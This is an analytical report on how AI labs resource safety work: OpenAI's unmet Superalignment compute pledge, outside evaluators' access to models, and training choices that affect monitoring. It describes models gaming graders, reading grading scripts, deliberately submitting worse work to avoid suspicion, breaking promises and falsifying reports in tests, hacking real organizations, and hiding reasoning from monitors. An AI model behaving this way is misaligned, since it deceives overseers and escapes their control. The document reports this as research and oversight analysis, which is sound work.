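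OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of the promise. Near the top, OpenAI announced the new team and said in the same sentence that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it assigned the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over four years. It called the new team its main bet in basic research but expected many other teams to contribute.

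When Filan interviewed him, Leike gave both versions in a single sentence, saying that the compute was for "this effort" and then adding "or to the effort of aligning superintelligence". The podcast host Rob Wiblin left out the words "secured to date" when he told listeners that OpenAI would give over 20% of its computational resources to a project that Leike would oversee. Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount" in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

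Some members of OpenAI's previous alignment team had made the company's best current models, such as GPT-4, behave as intended, while others had studied problems that future models might cause. After ChatGPT succeeded, the work on current models moved to other teams and grew to involve more than a hundred people. The Superalignment team kept the research on future problems. This division of labour made sense, but it left the team with a weakness that had little to do with compute, since few product teams needed its work in the short term. Strategic contingencies theory, in which departments gain power by solving problems for others, would predict trouble for a team in this position.

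### Refused requests and the end of the team

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that the team never got the promised compute. Its quarterly budget was far below 20%, and executives routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, told the team about the refusals. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

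The team still had enough compute to produce some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model successfully controlled a stronger one, a rough stand-in for humans trying to control an AI smarter than they are. But one source said the compute shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

In May 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI, and Leike resigned days later. Leike complained about compute and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. In response to Leike, Altman and Brockman set out a different approach to safety, with more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term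 risks had left by August.

That summer, US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour its promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it did, and that it had never meant the compute for one team alone. NDTV quoted a post in which Altman described the 20% as going to "safety efforts across the entire company".

The original wording supports OpenAI on that point, since the company had expected many teams to contribute, but it does not support broadening the promise from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. In 2023 OpenAI described the new team's research as an addition to its existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. If the company now counts all of this work towards the 20%, it can fulfil the promise partly with compute it was going to use anyway.

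The first numbers came out in April 2026. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it had received 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping the better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

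Some of Farrow and Marantz's four sources may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two reports are not necessarily independent. Tech Brew repeated the 1–2% figure but took it from the New Yorker. People who have fallen out with an employer may also remember the worst quarters more clearly than the others. Still, the two reports are consistent with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name, and OpenAI has not published a figure that contradicts them.

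### What 20% could have meant

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute in the fourth.

Suppose a company has secured 100 units of compute and promises 20 of them to safety over four years. If it uses 100, 200, 400 and then 800 units in those years, the promised units are 20% of the compute it had secured but only about 1.3% of the 1,500 units it uses in total.

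"Compute" can also mean an amount of chip time or a set of machines. A company that sets aside a fifth of its 2023 machines for four years provides 20 units a year, or 80 in total. People who heard that OpenAI was giving 20% of its compute to safety might have expected a fifth of each year's growing total, which would be 300 units over the same four years.

| Meaning of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute used |
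|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20 units, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 1.3% |
| A fifth of the original machines | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| A fifth of each year's compute | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

If a company's use grows by a factor of $g$ each year, a promise of 20% of the first year's compute comes to the following share of four years' use:

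$$\frac{0.2}{1+g+g^2+g^3}$$

With $g=2$ this is 1.3%, and with $g=3$ it is 0.5%. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's capacity has roughly tripled every year, so the promised compute shrank as a share of the company's total faster than in the example.

All of Kahn's sources said the team never had anything close to 20% even of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so growth after that date can't explain the shortfall. The team existed for only about ten months, so the comparison should use the first year. On the invented scale, the 1–2% of the company's compute that the team reportedly got is 1 or 2 units in that year. An even schedule would have given it 5 units, and a fifth of the machines 20. The reported amount fits only a schedule that left nearly all of the compute to the end.

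OpenAI can thus defend itself on the literal wording, since it had until mid-2027 to hand over the rest. On a narrow reading, it could even have kept the promise by giving 1–2% of its compute every year. That would be 15 to 30 of the 1,500 units, most of them arriving in the fourth year as the company grew. But this reading is hard to reconcile with what Murati reportedly told Leike. Giving up 1.3% of a company's compute is quite realistic, so she probably understood the promise to mean much more.

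OpenAI could reasonably have planned to give the team most of its compute in the later years. Leike hoped to find the right techniques within two years and mostly finish the automated researcher within three, and running it at scale would then have taken far more compute than building it. However, the team was already asking for more compute in its first year, and executives refused. Early compute may also be more useful because researchers can apply what they learn from it to protect later models. Under the baseline assumptions of Gan's model, the best policy moves compute from customers to safety early.

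The age of the chips also matters. If an old chip does a third as much work per hour as a new one, a team using old chips for 2% of the company's chip hours does about 0.7% of its calculations, assuming the rest of the company uses new ones. Old chips may also lack the memory or fast connections needed for experiments on the largest models, and the team can't make up for that by waiting longer.

### Compute and support from the top

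Kahn's sources attributed the shortage to the loss of Sutskever's influence. In November 2023 Sutskever, who was on OpenAI's board, voted to fire Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever lost his board seat and never came back to work. According to the sources, he no longer had access to the team's research or any role in directing it. They described him as the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute. Five of them said the problems got worse after he was gone.

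This account supports part of the view that a safety team's place in the organization matters less than people assume. Leike kept his title, the public promise remained in force, and, as far as anyone has reported, the team kept its place in the organization chart. Yet the team found chips harder to get after it lost a powerful ally.

One source disagreed, telling Kahn that the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, the chief scientist and co-founder couldn't secure the compute even while he sat on the board, which would make his support a weaker explanation. But the accounts are closer than they seem, because a problem that "worsened" in November must already have existed. The team may have been short of chips in the summer and shorter still by winter.

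Over the same months, OpenAI also had to serve a growing number of ChatGPT users and prepare GPT-4o, which it presented in May 2024. Both needed chips, so the team might have had more trouble getting compute that winter even with Sutskever in charge. Executives may also have trusted his team less after he voted to remove their chief executive, which is a separate explanation from the team lacking a defender. Monthly records of flex requests from several research teams could help separate these explanations. If refusals rose for every team, the chip shortage was probably the cause, while a rise only for the Superalignment team would point to Sutskever's loss of standing.

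In this case, compute seems to have been more a result of influence than a source of it. OpenAI promised the chips when its chief scientist cared about the problem and Altman wanted to keep researchers who cared about it too. The Star reported that Google similarly offered more compute to Anna Goldie, a researcher who was about to leave for a startup, but she left anyway. Promising future compute is a particularly easy way to keep people, because the company benefits immediately and can delay providing the chips. OpenAI closed the team when Leike and Sutskever left, so their departure didn't get it any more compute.

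The shortage of chips probably also reduced the team's influence, because it led to fewer striking results, which gave executives less reason to provide more chips. But we can't tell from this case how much influence a safety team with a fifth of a company's compute would have had, because the Superalignment team never received it. The reports also don't mention any model that OpenAI changed or delayed because of the team's work. With more compute, the team might have written better papers on future problems and still had little effect on the next release.

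Formal authority also mattered more in this case than the view about access would suggest. McGrew, Murati and other executives had the recognized right to allocate chips, and they used it. At the University of Illinois, seats on the board that awarded research money were associated with larger awards, and a safety team with a binding vote on the compute budget might have done better than one with a public promise. The promise had no yearly schedule, no agreed method of calculation and nobody outside the company to enforce it, so the team had little to appeal to once executives disagreed.

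### What companies disclose

Anthropic has published the clearest figure for a company's safety compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company divides its compute. Safety work took about 6% of the compute for AI research and development in the week of 13–20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development done by AI itself took about 12%.

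This 6% is not directly comparable with the 1–2% at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is one team's share of all the company's compute, while Anthropic's covers all safety work but only as a share of research and development compute. If half of Anthropic's compute went to research and development, safety work would have used about 3% of the total. Anthropic's figure also covers a single week, which may have been unusual, for instance if a large training run had just begun or ended. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, which would make them more believable.

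OpenAI has published its estimate of monitoring costs but not the overall share of its compute that goes to safety. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman said of Astra that "so much of the compute goes into safety and alignment", but gave no number. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published any figure for safety compute.

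Even a published share of compute depends on what the company counts as safety. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers began as alignment research and, as Leike explained, became a large part of making ChatGPT a good product. A company could count the same work as either safety or product development. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would count doubtful cases as capabilities research because they expect companies to relabel their work if a rule limits such research. They accept that this would misclassify some harmless work.

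*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log the chip hours, user and model for each piece of work, and list monitoring separately from research and development. An outsider could then see whether a growing safety budget went to research or only to monitoring more models. Dean and Larsen think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough for their main purpose, verifying large cuts in capabilities research, such as a fall from 66% of a company's compute to 20%. It would be much less useful for checking a promise to a safety team, whose entire budget may be smaller than the error.

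## Access to models before release

A safety team can use its compute only on models the company lets it access, and the form of access varies widely. Some testers get the same chat window as a paying customer, while others can open copies saved during training and examine their internal calculations. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, surveyed AI companies about the highest level of access any outside tester had received before a release. Its list of levels started with the ordinary interface, with customers' filters on.

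### Versions of the finished model

Testers who have only the finished product can look for harmful answers and for prompts that get around the safeguards. Anyone with an account can do this, and thousands of customers will try things that no safety team would think of. But if a product such as ChatGPT won't explain how to grow a pathogen, an outsider can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge, has learned to refuse, or wrote an answer that a separate filter blocked. These testers also can't find problems until after the launch.

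With a near-final version, testers can do the same work while the company still has time to act on the results. But the company may keep changing the model or its filters, so the results may describe a version it never releases. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, could not verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with them. According to Transformer, the company also said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity way of getting forbidden cybersecurity help.

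Neither version is good for measuring what a model could do if misused. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, can hide an ability without removing it, and the ability matters if someone later bypasses the refusals or steals the weights. Testers therefore want a version without refusal training and with the filters off. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute models without guardrails in the summer of 2025, when the two were working to prevent biological misuse of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The institute also received prototypes of the safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to the models OpenAI used for safety monitoring. It called this in-depth access necessary. Testers find weaknesses in a safeguard faster when they can see how it works than when they can only test it through a chat window.

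Testers may also get a model's full chain of thought, which companies often keep from customers. In its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR could read the raw chains of thought of each company's most capable internal models. The main conclusion of METR's *Progress Report* (2026) is that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without humans knowing. Testers with only the finished products could hardly have judged this, since they wouldn't have known how the companies used their models internally.

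### How o3 changed during training

All of these versions can come from the end of training, when it is hard to tell how a habit arose. To find out, testers need a series of checkpoints. In the best public example, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared four checkpoints from one RL run of OpenAI's model o3. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether the model did what its users and developers wanted or what it expected its grader to reward. Ordinary tests can't separate the two, because a decent grader mostly rewards what the developers want. A model that aims only for the grader's reward will score just as well, but may behave badly when it isn't being graded or when the grader is wrong.

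The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They used a language model to write thousands of fake memos, news articles and training manuals about a world in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership insists on double ones. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. Both kinds of quotation mark work equally well, so if each copy adopts the style its grader supposedly rewards, it is most likely following the grader.

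Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been quicker, but a model might not believe such odd claims, and a capable one may take them for a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 took them for a test and wrote the code the user's way. Documents about only one party's preference didn't work either. In early trials, the models tended to infer that other people shared that preference, so a model could adopt the grader's style to please the user. Giving the two parties opposing preferences removes that explanation.

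For each habit, such as using single quotation marks, the researchers compared two shares. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the habit when the grader likes it and the other party wants the opposite, and let $q$ be the share when the two trade places. The measure is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Each term converts a share to log-odds, which let the researchers compare rare habits with nearly universal ones. A positive $\Delta$ means that the model agreed with the grader.

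They first tried the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, each of which they had trained to please a different party: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in almost every comparison. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The original model already leaned that way, and this version had learned its role least well.

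The researchers then trained 36 copies of each o3 checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding habits, two directions, and six pairings of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a made-up European law that served as a control. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Results for the pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general. The shift toward the grader was pronounced in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

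Coding style is harmless, so the researchers repeated the comparison with honesty. In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can't finish its coding task without it. One copy of the model had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. The other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise.

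| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing, its odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high at the early checkpoint and about 68 times as high at the late one. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator, gave a similar pattern.

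A tester with only the late checkpoint could have measured the 78-point difference but would not have known that it had grown during training. Anyone who looked only at the copies that expected the grader to reward honesty would have seen broken promises fall from 24% to 9% and might have wrongly concluded that training had made the model more honest.

The checkpoints came from a run without safety training, so these percentages don't describe the o3 that OpenAI sold. Later checkpoints might also have learned the fake documents better than earlier ones. The researchers considered this and several other explanations, but thought a growing tendency to follow the grader explained the results best.

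For this study, OpenAI had to let the researchers retrain the four checkpoints as well as see them. The paper reports that the coding part alone involved 144 retrained copies, each trained on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and roughly 600,000 sample answers. A team with the same checkpoints but very little compute could not have done the study.

The results came too late to affect o3, which OpenAI had released more than a year before the paper appeared. A safety team that made the same comparison during the training run could have asked for a different grader before the later stages. But the study may have helped the researchers get further access. Apollo Research describes its current pilot inside OpenAI as building on this and other joint work, and one of the pilot's aims is to find out whether training gives models an incentive to subvert their own alignment.

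### Activations and training records

Even someone with access to every checkpoint can think a model is behaving better than it is. Højmark and colleagues collected several examples from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In one, a version of Claude Mythos obtained a task's answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. Someone who saw only the submitted solution would have taken it for honest, mediocre work.

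Reading a model's chain of thought sometimes reveals that it is reasoning about how it will be graded. Snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 from early in training, for example, speculated in writing about what a grader would probably check. But models don't write everything down, and their activations, the numbers they compute internally on the way to an answer, can contain traces of what they left out. In about 5% of the RL episodes that Anthropic sampled, a monitor of Opus 4.8's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading.

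A detector like this may be picking up something that only accompanies thoughts about grading. Anthropic went further with Claude Fable 5. The model's activations differed between training environments that were easy to cheat and those that were not. This difference grew over training, as did reasoning about graders that the model did not write out. When the researchers pushed the activations away from the pattern associated with the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, which is fairly strong evidence that the pattern affected its behavior.

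Activations still don't explain how a model came to focus on its grader. The training records are more likely to explain this, since they include the tasks, the data, the graders' code and the log of restarts and repairs. In up to a third of samples on some tests, some o3 checkpoints searched for their grading script and read it. From the training records, a tester could learn which tasks had made such a script accessible and how often reading it had raised the score. The log would also help to settle Apollo's worry about repeated patches, because it would show whether engineers had repaired the grader or had only trained the model until the alarming text disappeared.

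This ranking is not strict. A team may have the final model's activations but none of its earlier checkpoints, and some dangers depend on things outside the model. Apollo Research points out that a misaligned model could do serious damage during internal use, long before release, and that the risk depends heavily on whether the company's monitors cover all of that use and how staff respond to an alarm. To assess this risk, a tester may learn more from a week watching how the company works than from access to another version of the model.

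### Time to test

Testers with good access can still run out of time, because they need one round of tests to find a flaw and another to check the repair. Suppose each round takes four days and engineers need five days to fix the flaw. The whole process takes 13 days, so testers with two weeks can finish it. If they have only one week, they can report the flaw but not check the repair, and the company launches the model relying on its engineers' assurance that the repair works. The AI Security Institute ended up in roughly this position with GPT-5.5, though not necessarily for lack of time.

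More compute shortens a round of testing only up to a point, because testers can run many trials at once but can't speed up a single long one. This matters more as models take on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained for long-running work. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had learned, and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. The finding clearly changed a decision, but it came from watching the model at work, and OpenAI described the pause as the company's own step without crediting a safety team.

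Early access partly makes up for a short final testing period. A safety team with access to a model from its first checkpoints can write and debug its tests during training, and then only has to run them on the final version. If the team first gets access a week before launch, it has to spend some of that week working out what to test.

Short visits can work when the question is narrow. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, also in three weeks. Weaknesses in a monitor are also convenient for an outsider to find, because engineers can often patch them without retraining the model.

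### What outside evaluators can change

An employee's influence may come from rank, friendships or a manager's trust as well as from access. Outside evaluators have no rank in the company and can't approve or block anything there, so comparing what they achieve with more and less access roughly shows the effect of access alone. The comparison is rough because companies choose whom to let in, and because evaluators can also gain influence by publishing what they find or, in the case of a government institute, by telling ministers.

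The AI Security Institute's work with Anthropic is probably the clearest case in which outside access led to a change. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic described giving government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information. The researchers also tried to get round early safeguards, and their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences. Safeguards are among the easier things to change shortly before a launch, so this case doesn't show whether Anthropic would have altered a training run or delayed a release on the institute's advice.

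In April 2026 the institute was the only government organization outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, and that security experts cited them widely. Still, Anthropic later withheld the model's successor from the institute before release, according to a Financial Times report summarized in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. eWeek reported that only selected American organizations could use the successor.

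Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and the rights of artists, concluded that an institute dependent on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The Next Web also gave the case for patience. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so Anthropic's choice may have been a single decision rather than a new policy. Either way, the institute lost the chance for its findings to change the safeguards before launch, and it had no recourse because Anthropic had always been free to refuse.

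The public can't easily follow such changes. After Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, a parliamentarian asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered in January 2026 that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

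Companies have reasons for caution besides commercial secrecy. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was tightening its tests by adding live monitoring to block malicious agents and new limits on agents' internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models had hacked into real organizations during routine tests before release. A model without safeguards is the most informative version for measuring dangerous abilities, but probably also the worst one to lose control of. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, though the key was for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

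### METR inside Anthropic

METR has examined Anthropic's claims several times, with growing access. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw drafts of the report with and without redactions and obtained further non-public evidence, which led to several revisions of both documents. METR influenced how Anthropic argued its case rather than the models themselves, but this is still more influence than most outsiders have.

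METR (2026) was harsher in May about Anthropic's report on the risks of AI that automates AI research, judging that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected that a staff survey on the use of the model provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

METR then worked inside Anthropic to produce its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and headcount. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving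 its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR learned from the private version of an Anthropic risk report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR used numbers in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. An outsider with public test scores could have made some estimate of the speedup, but could not have examined the company's own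 figures.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Access makes this sort of disagreement possible. However, the review came out more than three months after 15 July, and METR had meanwhile evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, before its release. The review could therefore correct the public record, but it was late for any decision about the July models.

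Readers also had to take much of the assessment on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say what kinds of evidence were missing. In its pilot with four companies earlier in the year, METR had reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. With deeper access to a company, more of what an evaluator learns is probably a trade secret. Redactions weaken outsiders in particular, because they can't block a company's decisions and a public report is their main way to put pressure on it.

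New terms of access may help. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space and could use internal tools. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that their tools are roughly those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures, and METR may say publicly whether it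 thinks a redaction was justified.

These categories are narrower than "any non-public information", though the argument over Astra's architecture makes architectures an awkward exception. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also noted that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models for the November assessment. That work began two months before the announcement, so it does not fairly test what employee-like access can achieve.

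Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September that embedded evaluators would verify the company's safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too small and too close to the company to be a real check, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

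METR has twice published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike, which is some evidence that it is not too close to the company. The concern that a company can revoke access is harder to answer, and the British institute's experience with Mythos 5.1 supports it. An evaluator who expects to need the company's permission again next year may soften a finding without being asked. More access could make this worse, because the evaluator would have more to lose.

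Access also has to go to people who can use it. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported. Anthropic also lists expertise and independence among the things evaluators need, and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. This shared investment may make it harder for Accenture than for METR to convince people that it is independent.

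### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described third-party assessments mainly as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims the company had already made about a model's critical abilities and safeguards. OpenAI went further on 16 November 2026, when *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for pilot assessments of its alignment work, safeguards and monitoring. TMTPost's *OpenAI引入四家独立机构开展AI安全评估*, a Chinese news brief, reported that the evaluators could consult internal models, source code and training data. That would put them near the top of the range of access, at least for the questions they have agreed to study.

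Each agreement has its own limits. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week placement in OpenAI's offices for staff from Transluce, a research organization that builds tools for studying AI behaviour. They will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking after pretraining. This is a sensible use of a short visit because a test that Transluce improves can catch problems in later models, whereas finding a problem in one model helps mainly with that model.

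Apollo's four-month pilot operates under what Apollo calls scoped rules of access. Apollo wants to know whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will probably need checkpoints and records from training runs in progress to answer the first question, so the exact scope of its access will determine how much it can find out.

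Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but, like NPR, thought the pilots fell short of what Altman had pledged on 12 September. OpenAI employees can, within limits, follow a suspicion from one project to the next, while an evaluator with a fixed scope may have to negotiate before doing so. OpenAI's protocols include sections on scope, dispute resolution and conversations with employees, the last of which is a delicate subject after OpenAI's dispute with Korbak over his contact with METR.

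If the pilots began when the evaluators announced them, Transluce will finish around the end of December and Apollo in March 2027. So OpenAI has probably not yet had to decide how to respond to an unwelcome final report from either.

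## A voice in how models are trained

OpenAI will already have settled much of what Apollo Research and Transluce are studying by the time they report on their pilots at the company. Evaluators can still recommend better monitoring or a later launch at that point, but they have to request changes to the architecture, data or grader earlier, while those choices are still open.

### What builders settle before any test

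Astra shows how hard it can be to repair a model after training. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI found the model could make its chain of thought less revealing when prompted to, but not more revealing. OpenAI is studying whether it can reverse part of the problem in future training runs, but that won't help anyone who has to monitor Astra.

*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) described two main ways to train good behaviour, each with a weakness. A company can choose pretraining data that teaches the model good conduct, but later RL on very hard tasks can teach the model to twist its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever reaches the goal. A company can also score the model's actions in RL against written principles, which works well on average but depends on whether training covered the right situations. During the break-in at Hugging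 Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but did other things that violated the spirit of their training.

Builders also decide whether the grader may see the chain of thought. If the grader scores only results, the model gains nothing directly by hiding its reasoning. If the grader also punishes sentences about cheating, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not writing about it, and the second may be easier to learn. OpenAI has tried to keep graders from seeing the reasoning since o1-preview, its first reasoning model. Pachocki says the company hid that model's chain of thought from users mainly to protect it from such pressure in the long run. The benefit came later, when investigators used chains of thought to work out what the agents at Hugging Face had done. No test of o1-preview would have shown it.

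Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) notes that a hard-to-monitor architecture is easier to abandon at the research stage. However, the evidence available that early is weak. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, Guan, Wang and colleagues warned that monitorability might be fragile under new training methods, new data or continued scaling. Readable reasoning in a small trial model may therefore be weak evidence that the full-size model's reasoning will be readable.

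### What a seat in planning consists of

A safety team's role in planning a training run can range from seeing the plan to having the power to delay the run. A team that sees the plan for a model like Astra learns before training starts that part of the model will loop. If the team can comment, it can warn that looping could hide reasoning. If it can propose changes, it might suggest limiting the number of loops or training two small models to measure the effect. If it can delay the run, it can do so until the results are in.

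The clearest public statement about seeing and commenting on training plans is Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. It describes an internal council, chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, that evaluates the company's research and projects. Evaluating a project doesn't necessarily mean seeing the plan for each training run, let alone in time to change it.

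Proposals are better documented because their effects can be seen in the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety work at every stage of training, from the composition of the pretraining data to grading in RL. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker that tried to slip it malicious instructions, and added protections for users under 18 in the later stages of training. The security firm Gray Swan then estimated that its own attacks, given 15 attempts per scenario, would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

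Someone who cared about safety got these measures into the training, but OpenAI does not say whether a safety team or the model's builders proposed them. The builders also had a commercial reason to include them, because customers want a model that resists attackers. Asking the builders to give up a more efficient architecture would be a much harder test of a safety team's influence.

### How recurrent depth hides reasoning

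To write each token, an ordinary language model passes the text once through a stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. The number of layers limits how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to write something. For a longer argument, it writes intermediate results in its chain of thought and reads them back. Nobody designed this limit to help with oversight, and Tomek Korbak called it "serendipitous" in his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*.

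Recurrent depth raises the limit by repeating some of the layers. If $a$ layers run once and $b$ layers run $k$ times, the number of steps in a row is

$$d = a + kb$$

A hypothetical model with 60 layers normally takes 60 steps. If its builders loop 20 of those layers four times, it takes $40 + 4 \times 20 = 120$ steps, and with 32 loops it would take 680. The results carried from one loop to the next exist only as numbers that people can't read. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a more careful version of this count, based on a definition from Google DeepMind. The count is a rough measure of how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows.

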